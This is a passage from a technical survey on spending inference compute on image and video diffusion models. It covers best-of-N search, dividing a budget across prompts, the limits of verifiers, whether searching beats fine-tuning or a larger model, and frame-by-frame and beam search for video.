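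Difficulty also depends on the model, since the result reversed for one type of prompt. When a prompt asked for specific numbers of two kinds of object, people judged best-of-16 correct 36.7% of the time and the fine-tuned model only 18.3%. This may be because the fine-tuned model was trained on prompts that asked it to count only one kind at a time.

### Why the evaluators disagree

The size of the gap varied widely between the two automatic evaluators. On the images where human labels showed a gap of 5.5 points, best-of-16 was 10.8 points behind when scored by the detector and half a point ahead when scored by the vision-language model. Bhatnagar used the human labels to identify the mistakes each evaluator made.

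| Evaluator | Correct images it passed (best-of-16 / fine-tuned) | Wrong images it passed (best-of-16 / fine-tuned) | Best-of-16 minus fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% | −10.8 |
| Vision-language model | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% | +0.5 |
| Both must pass | 77.9% / 87.4% | 11.0% / 7.3% | −10.1 |

The detector missed more of the base model's correct images than of the fine-tuned model's. Most of this imbalance came from prompts that mention colours. The detector used the same colour classifier as the program that scored images during fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model may have learned to produce colours that this classifier recognises easily. That can't be the whole explanation, because the imbalance remained when Bhatnagar replaced the classifier with one trained elsewhere.

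The vision-language model recognised correct images from both models equally well, but it passed about a third of the wrong images that the search had selected. A similar vision-language model had already ranked these images above 15 others, so their mistakes tended to be ones that such models overlook. People judged 70.4% of the selected images correct. The first vision-language model passed 95% of these and 34.7% of the rest, which gives a reported success rate of 77.1%.

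These errors also affect how a user should divide a budget. A strict evaluator makes some prompts look harder than they are, so they get extra images. A lenient one makes hard prompts look solved, so the search stops too early.

### Where the next image helps most

Suppose for now that the success rates are known and the verifier is perfect. If a prompt has success rate $p$ and already has $k$ images, one more raises the chance of having a correct one by

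$$\big[1-(1-p)^{k+1}\big]-\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=p(1-p)^k$$

The new image only matters if the first $k$ have all failed, which has probability $(1-p)^k$, and it then succeeds with probability $p$. To find the success rate at which it helps most, take the derivative with respect to $p$ and set it to zero:

$$(1-p)^{k-1}\big[1-(k+1)p\big]=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

A second image helps most on a prompt whose images succeed half the time. A tenth helps most at a success rate of 10%, and a 100th at 1%. The best use of a budget is to give each new image to the prompt with the largest $p(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the prompt's success rate and $k$ is the number of images it already has.

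For example, take 24 images and three prompts with success rates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.001.

| Images for each prompt | Chance at $p=0.9$ | Chance at $p=0.1$ | Chance at $p=0.001$ | Prompts solved on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 8 / 8 | 1.000 | 0.570 | 0.008 | 1.58 |
| 2 / 21 / 1 | 0.990 | 0.891 | 0.001 | 1.88 |
| 2 / 7 / 15 | 0.990 | 0.522 | 0.015 | 1.53 |

Moving images from the easy prompt to the middle one helps a lot. Giving most of the images to the hardest prompt is worse than an even split, because with 15 images there, the chance that at least one will succeed is only 1.5%. The 2/21/1 split is the best that gives every prompt at least one image. Without that requirement, the rule would give the hardest prompt no images until the middle one had 44.

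A much larger budget reverses this advice. With 1,000 images, the best split gives about 4 to the easy prompt, 53 to the middle one and 943 to the hardest. It solves 2.61 prompts on average, compared with 2.28 for an even split. The easy and middle prompts are almost certain to succeed by then, so nearly all the benefit of additional images comes from the hardest one.

With many prompts, a user can set a minimum gain per image and stop generating images for a prompt when the next one would add less than that. The table uses a minimum of one extra solved prompt per 100 images.

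| Success rate in a single draw | Images worth generating | Chance of at least one correct image |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 99% |
| 50% | 6 | 98% |
| 20% | 14 | 96% |
| 10% | 22 | 90% |
| 5% | 32 | 81% |
| 2% | 35 | 51% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% |

The number rises as prompts get harder, then drops sharply to zero. This matches the pattern in language models, where extra computation helped most on questions of medium difficulty. With a real verifier, extra computation is even less useful on the hardest prompts, because the verifier often picks a wrong image when correct ones are rare.

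### Budgets for image editing

In image editing, a model changes an existing picture according to an instruction, such as making a parked plane take off. Qu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Scale to Speed*, propose a rule that gives the most candidates to the edits that start worst. The system generates one edit and a vision-language model gives it a score $S$. The budget for that edit is then

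$$N_a=N_{\min}+\Big\lceil (N-N_{\min})\Big(1-\frac{S}{S_{\max}}\Big)^{\gamma}\Big\rceil$$

where $N$ is the full budget, $N_{\min}$ is the smallest budget allowed, $S_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, and the brackets mean rounding up. The setting $\gamma$ controls how strongly the score affects the budget. Qu and colleagues chose 0.15, which makes the rule quite mild. With a full budget of 32, and assuming a minimum of 1 and scores out of 10, an edit that scores 0 gets 32 candidates, one that scores 5 gets 29, and one that scores 9 still gets 23. Only a perfect score reduces the budget to 1.

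They tested the rule on three editing models with a full budget of 32.

| Editing model | Evaluations with a fixed budget | Evaluations with the rule | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 896 | 797 | 11% |
| BAGEL | 1,600 | 1,391 | 13% |
| Step1X-Edit | 896 | 778 | 13% |

Average quality changed by at most 0.001 points on a ten-point scale. A larger $\gamma$ saved more computation but began to lower quality. The complete method also discards weak and near-identical candidates early and stops after finding four convincing edits. It cut evaluations roughly in half, mostly through these additional steps.

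Qu and colleagues justify the rule by showing that edits with low first scores improved more from a large search than edits with high ones. Some of that difference would appear even if all edits were equally difficult, because a low first score is partly due to bad luck, and the best of 32 attempts will usually score much higher than an unlucky one.

The rule wastes computation in two situations. If the model can't make an edit at all, the first score is low and the rule gives the edit the full budget with no benefit. The 2/7/15 split has the same problem, in a more extreme form than the rule with its mild setting. The rule also assigns too much computation when an ordinary edit happens to fail on its first attempt. An edit that succeeds half the time then gets almost the full budget, when five more attempts would be enough 97% of the time.

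The rule makes more sense when few edits are impossible and the budget is large enough to solve the difficult ones. Image editing may suit it, because the original picture limits how much can go wrong. For most edits whose best score was between 7 and 9, more than 15 candidates tied for that score, so the easier edits could have used many fewer images.

Yu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing*, avoid basing the budget on a single score. Their system, VeriLatent, draws noises in rounds:

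1. Draw a batch of noises and run 6 of the 28 denoising steps on each.
2. Compare the predicted result with the original picture, while both are still compressed arrays, to find the areas that are changing.
3. Have a vision-language model score whether these are the areas the instruction refers to.
4. Stop when a set number of candidates have passed a threshold, or when the budget runs out. In either case, finish only the best candidates and choose among them.

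The search may stop after one batch for an easy edit but continue for a difficult one. A single unlucky draw does little harm, because the next success can end the search. An impossible edit will still use the whole budget unless the verifier wrongly accepts some candidates. Yu and colleagues report 5.5 to 6 times fewer evaluations than best-of-N. Much of the saving probably comes from judging candidates after 6 steps instead of 28, which takes about a fifth of the computation.

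### Finding out how hard a prompt is

The allocation rule requires success rates that a user doesn't normally have, and a few trial images aren't enough to distinguish a difficult prompt from a nearly impossible one. With eight images, a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 produces no correct image 43% of the time, and one with a success rate of 0.001 produces none 99% of the time. About 40 images would usually separate the two, but that is more than the whole budget in the example.

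Trial images aren't wasted, though, because each one could be the image the user keeps. A simpler procedure is therefore to generate one image for each prompt, remove the prompts that now have a correct one, and repeat with the rest. With the three example prompts and 24 images, this solves 1.73 prompts on average. That is fewer than the 1.88 for the best fixed split but more than the 1.58 for equal shares, and the procedure doesn't require knowing the success rates.

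Taking the unsolved prompts in turn is a sensible default because each failure is evidence that a prompt is hard. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that the next image succeeds after $k$ failures would be

$$\frac{1}{k+2}$$

This is 50% for a new prompt and 10% after eight failures. So when nothing else distinguishes the prompts, the one with the fewest failures should get the next image.

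The procedure also needs a point at which to give up. Suppose that the share of unsolved prompts falls like $k^{-\alpha}$, as it does when many prompts have very low success rates. The chance that the next image solves one of the remaining prompts is then about

$$\frac{\alpha}{k}$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, roughly the value that fitted SANA 1.5's GenEval scores, this chance falls to 1% after 20 failures. Bhatnagar's deep search gives a rough check on $\alpha$. Increasing the tries from 128 to 1,024 solved 10 of the 20 prompts tested, which corresponds to $\alpha\approx0.33$. Another 13 prompts, on which both models had failed, got no extra tries. If none of those were solvable within 1,024 tries, $\alpha$ would be about 0.17. Both values imply that after 128 failures, the next image's chance of success is only about one in several hundred.

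Stopping at the first correct image requires a strict verifier, especially on hard prompts. A person can verify images well when there are few prompts. The labellers who looked through the base model's images worked in much the same way, and three images were usually enough to find a correct one when the prompt didn't specify a position.

Another option is to predict difficulty from the prompt's text. In *Naïve PAINE*, Kim, Thai and colleagues (2026) first examined how much image scores depend on the prompt. They generated 20 images for each of 50 prompts with several diffusion models and scored them with PickScore, a model that predicts human preferences. The average and spread of the scores both varied from prompt to prompt. As in Bhatnagar's data, noises that scored well on one prompt generally did no better than other noises on a different prompt.

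They then trained a small network to predict the score from the prompt and the noise before generating anything. Without the noise as input, the network predicts a prompt's average score. Across four image models, the rank correlation between predicted and actual averages was between 0.69 and 0.74, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. The typical error was less than 4%, but most prompts have similar scores. If the averages are normally distributed, guessing the same value for every prompt would give an error of about 5%. The network's error is between a quarter and two fifths lower than that, so it is useful for a rough ranking but not for setting exact budgets.

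The prediction takes a few milliseconds, but training took a lot of compute because Kim and colleagues generated 20 images for each of 5,000 prompts with each image model. They didn't run a large human study, so it is uncertain how well the predictions reflect what people think of the images.

Another limitation of allocating images by average score is that, when scores are graded, the gain from another image depends on how much a prompt's scores vary. Estimating that variation takes a few trial images. A low predicted average might be a better reason to rewrite the prompt, which Kim and colleagues also suggest, than to generate more images.

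### Prompt type and success rate

Using a prompt's type to estimate its difficulty takes less compute, since a program can easily detect words like "left of" or "four bottles". But prompts of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty. Bhatnagar classified 48 of the 79 position prompts as hard and 31 as not hard. Another 108 hard prompts didn't specify a position, so giving extra images only to position prompts would miss most of the hard ones.

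The average success rate for a type of prompt is also misleading. Prompts that combine a colour with a position succeeded 14.2% of the time in a single draw. If they had all been equally difficult, 99% of them would have had at least one correct image among 32, but only 58.3% did. A budget calculated from the average would be too large for the easier prompts and mostly wasted on the nearly impossible ones. The success rate of the individual prompt is a better guide to how many images it needs, as Snell and colleagues found with maths questions.

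Prompt type is more useful for choosing an alternative to generating more images. Prompts that count two kinds of object and prompts that combine a colour with a position had similar success rates, and best-of-16 reached about 35% on both. The fine-tuned model, however, was correct for only 16.1% of the counting prompts and 73.4% of the position prompts. A user with both models should therefore keep sampling from the base model for counting prompts and switch to the fine-tuned model for position prompts, but couldn't tell this from the success rate alone.

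How far to trust the verifier also depends on the prompt type. Bhatnagar measured how often the verifiers ranked a correct image above a wrong one for the same prompt. They did so 87 to 89% of the time for prompts about positions, but only 66 to 69% of the time for prompts about the colours of two or three objects, and larger verifiers were hardly better. Some of the apparent errors on colours may be the evaluators' own. Generating extra images for these colour prompts is a poor use of compute until the user has a verifier that judges colours well.

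A service that handles many prompts could set the initial number of images and the choice of model by prompt type, then adjust the number for each prompt according to its results. These settings need testing on a large set of prompts. Bhatnagar found a way to stop weak candidates early that seemed to lower best-of-16 accuracy by only 1.2 points on 87 development prompts, but it lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on the 398 test prompts.

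## Searching with a small model or using a larger or fine-tuned one

The computation needed to generate 16 images with a small model might instead go toward generating one image with a larger model, or toward training that makes a single image more likely to be right. Search uses extra computation on every prompt, while training uses it once, so the better choice depends partly on how many prompts the model will serve.

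### A small language model against one 14 times larger

Snell and colleagues compared PaLM 2-S* with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters, matching the total computation each used for training and inference. The small model could search or revise its answers, while the large one answered each question once, at temperature zero.

Training a model with $P$ parameters on $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ tokens takes about $6PD_{\text{pretrain}}$ floating-point operations, and generating $D_{\text{inference}}$ tokens takes about $2PD_{\text{inference}}$. A model with $M$ times the parameters and the same training data multiplies both amounts by $M$. The small model can spend the difference on search. If $k$ is the factor by which its inference compute grows, the totals match when

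$$6PD_{\text{pretrain}}+k\cdot 2PD_{\text{inference}}=M\,(6PD_{\text{pretrain}}+2PD_{\text{inference}})$$

which gives

$$k=M+3\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}\,(M-1)$$

With $M=14$, the small model's allowance depends heavily on how much people use the models.

| Inference tokens per pretraining token | Small model's inference compute, compared with answering once |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
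| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 1 | 53 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

Snell and colleagues tested ratios of inference tokens to pretraining tokens of 0.16, 0.79 and 22. With light use, the compute saved by training the smaller model would be enough for hundreds of answers per question. With heavy use, the saving is spread over so many questions that it adds little to each, and the factor by which the small model can increase its compute per question approaches 14.

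Searching with the small model generally worked better on easy and medium questions, and when use was light. The larger model was usually better on hard questions or when use was heavy, although search still did better on easy questions under heavy use.

The pass@k formula helps explain why difficulty and use both matter. The table shows how often at least one of k answers is correct, which is the accuracy the small model could reach with a perfect verifier.

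| Small model's success rate in one attempt | 16 attempts | 53 attempts | 258 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 56% | 93% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 23% | 73% |
| 0.05% | 1% | 3% | 12% |

When the small model gets a question right 20% of the time, even 16 attempts are hard for a larger model to beat. But if the small model's success rate is only 0.05%, a larger model with a 20% success rate would beat all three search budgets.

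The experiment favoured the small model by leaving out the computation needed to estimate difficulty and by not letting the large model search. Snell and colleagues also kept the training data fixed, so they didn't test a larger model trained on more data.

A user choosing between published models is effectively in the heavy-use case, even with few prompts, because someone else has already trained them. Only inference compute matters to this user, and a model 14 times smaller can make about 14 attempts with the compute the larger model uses for one.

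### The same trade with image models

Ma and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ImageNet with three sizes of one model (SiT-B, SiT-L and SiT-XL, from smallest to largest). They measured budgets in estimated floating-point operations because each evaluation of a larger model takes more computation. At small inference budgets, SiT-L with search did better than SiT-XL. SiT-B performed too poorly without search for search to make up the difference. This resembles the language-model result, in which search helped only if the small model already had a reasonable chance of success.

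They also compared PixArt-Σ, a smaller text-to-image model, using search guided by the verifier ensemble, with single images from FLUX.1-dev on the DrawBench prompts. One unit of computation is the amount FLUX uses to make one image.

| Model | Computation | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, one image | 1 | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
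| PixArt-Σ | about 0.06 | 5.94 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 84.67 |
| PixArt-Σ | about 0.09 | 6.03 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 85.62 |
| PixArt-Σ | about 2.59 | 6.20 | 0.73 | 1.15 | 86.95 |

PixArt-Σ used about a tenth of the computation, yet it tied FLUX on CLIPScore and ImageReward and beat it on the other two measures. But the ensemble combines the first three scores in the table, so only the overall grade is a separate evaluation. PixArt-Σ was already slightly ahead on that grade at the smallest budget, so the table is weak evidence that search can help a model with worse grades catch up.

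These figures cover only inference compute, and Ma and colleagues describe them as approximate. Inference compute is the right comparison for a user who can download either model, but a developer deciding which model to train would also need to count training compute.

In the same study, searching with FLUX gave an overall grade of 86.42 with 16 images per prompt and 88.08 with 64. PixArt-Σ therefore did slightly better with about 2.6 units than FLUX did with 16, although a half-point difference on 200 prompts could be chance. FLUX's 88.08 was the highest grade, but it required a much larger budget.

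A very large search can make up for a big difference in quality between models. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, searching over 2,048 images per prompt let Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat a single image from SANA 1.5 on GenEval, but few users would generate that many to avoid switching to a newer model.

### Searching with a fine-tuned model

A fine-tuned model can still benefit from search. Ma and colleagues tested this with a version of SDXL that other researchers had trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of images to make the model more likely to produce the kind people preferred. Because the preference data came from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between images, Ma and colleagues replaced ImageReward in the ensemble with PickScore. The search budget of 1,280 NFE was enough for 32 images of 40 steps each.

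| Model | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 5.56 | 0.73 | 22.39 |
| SDXL with DPO | 5.59 | 0.74 | 22.54 |
| SDXL with DPO and search | 5.66 | 0.76 | 23.54 |

Search raised PickScore by 1.00, while DPO raised it by 0.15. However, the search selected for all three scores in the table. There is also no result for SDXL with search but without DPO, so the experiment can't show whether DPO still made a difference with search.

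Bhatnagar makes that missing comparison for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a version of it fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. The evaluators were separate from the verifier. The table shows the percentage of prompts with a correct image.

| Model and number of images | Objects the training reward could recognise | Other objects | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, one image | 27.2 | 67.1 | 41.2 |
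| Base, best-of-16 | 46.0 | 82.3 | 58.8 |
| Fine-tuned, one image | 54.6 | 92.8 | 68.0 |
| Fine-tuned, best-of-16 | 68.6 | 94.9 | 77.8 |

Search added about 18 points to the base model and 10 to the fine-tuned one. Combining search and fine-tuning gave the best result, and fine-tuning still added 19 points when both models generated 16 images. The prompts in the two groups also differ in type, so the kind of object doesn't explain the whole difference between the columns.

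### Why reinforcement learning helps less in a large search

In language models, the advantage of reinforcement learning often disappears when the model can make many attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training that rewarded answers a program could verify. The trained models were more accurate with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts.

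After training, models solved some problems more reliably but no longer solved others. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On a set of competition problems, the original model could also solve nearly all the problems that a trained model solved. The original models don't seem to have succeeded through lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 very difficult word problems that an original model had solved, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them.

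Distillation from a stronger teacher, by contrast, raised a language model's success at every number of attempts. The distillation that shortens denoising is a different procedure, and its students often fall behind their teachers in a large search. The reinforcement learning result may not be universal, since Bhatnagar cites work in which longer training let language models solve new problems.

Wang and Ying (2026) looked for the same reversal in images in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*. They generated 128 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and with versions fine-tuned by four reinforcement-learning methods. The fine-tuning used GenEval, and the test used the harder prompts of GenEval2. In the table, the column headings give the number of images searched, and the entries give the average score of the best one, out of 100.

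| Model | Guidance scale | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.5 | 18.0 | 33.7 | 49.8 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
| Flow-GRPO | 4.5 | 23.5 | 37.3 | 50.7 | 56.6 | 66.6 |
| GRPO-Guard | 4.5 | 24.0 | 36.4 | 48.8 | 54.5 | 64.4 |
| Base | 1 | 10.0 | 23.8 | 40.5 | 48.1 | 60.6 |
| DiffusionNFT | 1 | 18.3 | 29.9 | 41.5 | 46.8 | 56.1 |
| AWM | 1 | 20.4 | 32.4 | 43.9 | 49.1 | 58.1 |

At the same guidance scale, every fine-tuned model beat the base model with one image but lost to it with 128. The base model overtook GRPO-Guard between 8 and 16 images, and AWM between 32 and 64.

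The same number of images can take different amounts of computation. AWM generates images without guidance, which takes about half as many evaluations per image, so 16 of its images use about as much computation as 8 from the guided base model. With that budget, AWM scored 43.9 and the base model 41.9. When both budgets doubled, the base model scored slightly higher, at 49.8 compared with 49.1.

Reversals didn't occur on every task. When the models had to draw written text, the fine-tuned versions stayed ahead, but their lead shrank as scores approached the maximum. Models trained on human preferences kept about the same lead at every budget. On GenEval2, the effect of fine-tuning also depended on how many requirements a prompt contained. Fine-tuning helped a lot at one image on prompts with three or four requirements, but most of that gain disappeared in a large search. On prompts with nine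 or ten, it helped little even at one image, and all four fine-tuned models were behind at 128 images.

Wang and Ying explain these differences by looking at how fine-tuning changes the whole range of scores. Suppose you could rank all of a model's possible images for a prompt, and let $Q(u)$ be the score that a share $u$ of them fall below. If $\Delta Q(u)$ is the average change that fine-tuning makes at that rank, the fine-tuned model's lead with the best of $N$ images is

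$$A_N=\int_0^1 \Delta Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

The factor $Nu^{N-1}$ is the probability density of the best image's rank, $u$. On average, the best of $N$ images ranks above a fraction $N/(N+1)$ of all possible images, which is 50% for one image, 94% for 16 and 99.2% for 128. Changes near the top of the ranking therefore matter more as the search grows.

As an invented example, suppose fine-tuning raises the worst images by 20 points and lowers the best by 5, with a straight line between them, so that $\Delta Q(u)=20-25u$. The lead is then

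$$A_N=20-25\,\frac{N}{N+1}$$

It is 7.5 points with one image, zero with four and −3.5 with 16. The average image improved, but the rare images that a search would select got worse.

This is a natural result of the usual training objective. *What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) points out that standard reinforcement learning for language models raises the average score of a single answer, whereas best-of-N depends on the highest scores. A model can improve its average by producing more of its ordinary successes, even if it loses unusual ones. Bhatnagar's image data also show some loss of variety. By one measure, 32 images for the same prompt amounted to 4.3 clearly different images with the base model and 3.1 with the fine-tuned model.

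### Whether the reversal matters in practice

The reversal in Wang and Ying's experiment depends on a nearly ideal search, because the same metric selected and evaluated the images. As they argue, users could run this metric as a verifier, since it needs no reference image, but images that it scores too highly would still count as successes.

Bhatnagar found that the fine-tuned model's lead shrank as the number of images grew, but did not reverse. With a perfect verifier for both models, the lead fell from 26.8 points at one image to 11.8 at 32. With the ordinary verifier, it was still 19 points at 16 images. A reversal might appear with more images or less familiar prompts, since the experiment stopped at 32 images for most prompts and its prompts followed the wording used in fine-tuning.

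The fine-tuned model also solved some prompts that the base model missed even in 1,024 tries, while the base model solved only 3 that the fine-tuned model missed in 128 tries. But for language models, Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made almost no new problems solvable. The language-model finding therefore holds only partly for images. The advantage of fine-tuning usually shrinks with more samples, but whether it reverses depends on the task, the verifier and the budget.

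Developers can also train a model for use with search. Wang and Ying propose QUPO, which maximizes a weighted sum of the expected best scores from groups of different sizes instead of the average score. It credits each training image by how much it raises a group's expected best score. On GenEval2, a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained this way beat the base model at every reported budget, scoring 22.9 with one image and 70.0 with 128. On ConceptMix, another test of complicated prompts, it led by 4.7 points with one image but by only 0.2 with 128. Its advantage in a very large search is therefore small, but it avoids the loss that came with ordinary reinforcement learning.

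Training a model for a search over 128 outputs would normally require at least 128 samples per training prompt. For language models, Li and colleagues reduce this number by using the normal-curve method from their work on predicting search gains, which needs only a small group of samples. Training this way improved best-of-N results on instruction-following tasks. The same calculation could in principle work for images, but they tested it only on text.

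### When fine-tuning pays for itself

Fine-tuning can save computation if one image from the new model replaces a search with the old one. Let $H$ be the training time in GPU-hours, $c$ the seconds needed to generate one image, and $s$ the seconds needed to score it. Replacing best-of-N with a single unscored image saves $N(c+s)-c$ seconds per prompt, so the training pays for itself after

$$\frac{3600\,H}{N(c+s)-c}$$

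prompts. Bhatnagar measured 1.75 seconds per image on an A100 for both models and 0.04 seconds for the verifier. Best-of-16 therefore takes about 28.7 seconds, and a single image saves about 27 of them. At that rate, 1,000 GPU-hours of training pay for themselves after about 134,000 prompts.

The number of prompts needed to make up for the compute used in fine-tuning depends on the training method. The fine-tuned model took about 2,000 GPU-hours to train, its developers estimate, and saving that much compute would take about 267,000 prompts. A newer method reached a similar GenEval score in about 90 H100-hours. Counting each H100-hour as three A100-hours, Bhatnagar estimated that this method would make up for its training after about 36,000 prompts.

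The number of prompts needed to recover the compute spent on fine-tuning also depends on how many images the replaced search generated. If four were enough, fine-tuning would save only about 5.4 seconds per prompt, and recovering 1,000 GPU-hours would take about 665,000 prompts. The base model often needs only three or four images on prompts that don't ask for a position, if the choice among them is good. A service that still searches after fine-tuning also saves less. If it goes from 16 images to 4, with scoring in both cases, it recovers the 1,000 GPU-hours after about 168,000 prompts.

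The formula counts only computing time and leaves out failed training runs and the work of preparing prompts and a reward. It also does not account for differences in quality between the two outputs. This underrates fine-tuning for position prompts, where one image from the fine-tuned model was far more accurate than best-of-16. If a suitable fine-tuned model is already public, $H$ is zero for the user, who saves computing time from the first prompt.

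### Deciding what to pay for

The choice between search and another model depends on the mix of prompts, the number of prompts and the quality of the verifier. A trial with a few dozen prompts of each common type is enough for a first decision:

1. List the models that are already available, including larger ones and public fine-tuned versions. Ignore what their developers spent on training, and compare the time or price per image.
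2. Generate 16 images per prompt with each model. Grade them by hand, or with an evaluator unrelated to both the verifier and any reward used in fine-tuning. For each prompt type, record how often a single image is correct, how often the verifier's choice is correct, and how often at least one of the 16 is correct.
3. If the 16 images rarely include a correct one, use a different model for that type of prompt. Position prompts are the clearest example. If no available model does well, a larger search is unlikely to be affordable, and training becomes the main option.
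4. If correct images are usually present but the verifier misses them, improve the verifier or have a person choose. When neither is practical, prefer the model with the most accurate single images, since it depends least on selection.
5. If the verifier usually finds the correct images, keep searching with the current model while the number of prompts is small. Compare the expected number with the payback point before paying for fine-tuning, which also needs a reward that a program can calculate.

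A better verifier may be cheaper than a new model, but the trial should test this too. In one of Bhatnagar's human checks, replacing the 8-billion-parameter verifier with a 38-billion-parameter one reduced the base model's deficit from 6.5 to 2.3 points. Some of that improvement may have been chance, because the gain on the automatic evaluators was less than one point when averaged over all possible sets of 16 images.

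As an example of step 5, suppose a service runs best-of-16 on 20,000 prompts a month, which takes about 159 GPU-hours. Generating one image per prompt with a fine-tuned model would take about 10. The service would recover 2,000 GPU-hours of training in a little over 13 months, and the newer method's training in less than two. If best-of-4 already gave good enough images, recovering the 2,000 hours would take more than five years, and a newer base model would probably replace both the current model and its fine-tuned version before then.

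A user who can generate dozens of images per prompt should run the trial with that many instead of 16. With a strict verifier, the original model may overtake its fine-tuned version as the number of images grows, and a trial with one image per prompt would lead the user to discard the original.

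## Applying the findings to video

Video diffusion models also start from random noise, so a search can choose among noises much as it does for images. The differences are mostly practical. Each candidate takes much longer to generate, a clip can go wrong over time even if every frame looks good, and the available verifiers are weaker.

### What a video candidate costs

If a model takes four minutes to generate a short clip on one processor, best-of-16 takes 64 minutes and best-of-64 takes more than four hours. By comparison, generating 64 images takes less than two minutes at the 1.75 seconds per image that Bhatnagar measured.

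Researchers have saved compute by generating very short clips. *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search* (Oshima, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) mostly limited CogVideoX-5B to 17 frames and the larger Wan 2.1 to 33. At 16 frames per second, 33 frames last about two seconds. Problems that build up slowly, such as a character's clothes gradually changing, are hard to study in clips this short.

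Verifying videos is also slow. A search that scores 32 candidates at each of 50 denoising steps needs 1,600 scores. Oshima and colleagues assume that a large vision-language model takes 15 seconds to score a video, so scoring would take nearly seven hours per prompt.

Even these large models score video only roughly. On a set of human-rated videos, Gemini's scores correlated with people's at 0.49, and GPT-4o's at 0.51. If a similar correlation held among candidates for one prompt, and scores were normally distributed, choosing the best of 64 would raise true quality by about 1.15 standard deviations, half the gain from a perfect verifier. With a perfect verifier, five candidates would be enough for the same improvement.

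### Best-of-N with six video models

*Video-T1* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested best-of-N on six open video models of up to 5 billion parameters, with up to 30 noises per prompt. It used three verifiers, separately and combined by rank. It evaluated the results with VBench, a benchmark that scores 16 aspects of a video, including whether the right objects appear and whether the motion is smooth.

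Every model's scores rose with more noises and then approached a limit, so diminishing returns do appear in video. Liu and colleagues don't report how many noises it takes for the curves to flatten. The limit varied with the verifier, and combining verifiers improved the results further.

The table shows VBench scores without and with search. For the last three models, the second score is the better result from best-of-N or the frame-by-frame search described below.

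| Model | Total | Right object | Right scene | Multiple objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-5B | 81.6 → 84.4 | 85.2 → 99.4 | 53.2 → 63.1 | 62.1 → 84.5 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 80.9 → 83.9 | 83.4 → 88.9 | 51.1 → 52.9 | 62.6 → 63.8 |
| OpenSora 1.2 | 79.8 → 81.7 | 82.2 → 98.3 | 42.4 → 48.8 | 63.3 → 67.0 |
| Pyramid-Flow (SD3) | 81.7 → 85.3 | 86.7 → 90.3 | 43.2 → 58.4 | 50.7 → 78.0 |
| Pyramid-Flow (FLUX) | 81.6 → 86.5 | 93.5 → 99.7 | 47.7 → 56.1 | 61.1 → 88.9 |
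| NOVA | 78.6 → 79.8 | 91.4 → 93.9 | 45.2 → 47.7 | 67.9 → 69.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models gain more from search. The table supports this only partly, since CogVideoX-2B gained slightly more in total than CogVideoX-5B. But on prompts with multiple objects, the two started at nearly the same score, and the larger model gained 22 points while the smaller one gained 1. As with images, a model's average score for a single draw poorly predicts how much it will gain from search. The smaller model's videos may vary less, or it may fail mostly on prompts that it almost never gets right.

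### Building a video frame by frame

Most video diffusion models denoise all the frames together, so no frame is finished until denoising ends. Pyramid-Flow and NOVA are autoregressive, meaning they generate frames in order. The first frame of a partial video from these models is already final, like the first line of a partial answer from a language model. A search can therefore score that frame without predicting how it will look.

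Liu and colleagues use this in a method called Tree-of-Frames:

1. A language model splits the prompt into a description of the opening scene, the action and the ending.
2. The video model starts several different first frames. A verifier stops those that look unpromising once they are clear enough to judge, and compares the rest with the opening description.
3. The search extends the best beginnings, scoring them against the description of the action. It adds new branches at the transitions between stages and discards weak ones.
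4. A verifier checks the complete videos against the whole prompt and picks one.

The search saves computation by dropping candidates while they are still short. If it starts with 8 candidates and halves their number after each frame until one remains, a 20-frame video takes 8 + 4 + 2 + 17, or 31, frames to generate, whereas finishing all 8 takes 160. The actual search saved less because it also added branches. It reached scores similar to best-of-N with 3.2 times less computation on both versions of Pyramid-Flow and 2.9 times less on NOVA.

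The experiments used at most seven starting frames, and the curve beyond that is an extrapolation. A first frame contains no motion, so choosing among starting frames is likely to help more with objects and scenes than with movement.

### Looking ahead during denoising

Oshima and colleagues developed a beam search for models that denoise all frames together. At each step, the search creates $K$ noisy variants of each of $B$ partly denoised videos, giving $KB$ candidates. It then predicts the finished video from each candidate, scores these predictions, and keeps the $B$ candidates with the best scores.

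Early predictions of the finished video are blurred, as they are for images. To get a clearer prediction, the search can run six quick deterministic steps to the end, score the result, and then return to the noisy state. With 8 candidates per step, this lookahead matched or beat the search without lookahead using 32.

Lookahead did poorly in Snell and colleagues' language-model experiments, but it has more potential for video because unfinished videos are harder to judge than unfinished text.

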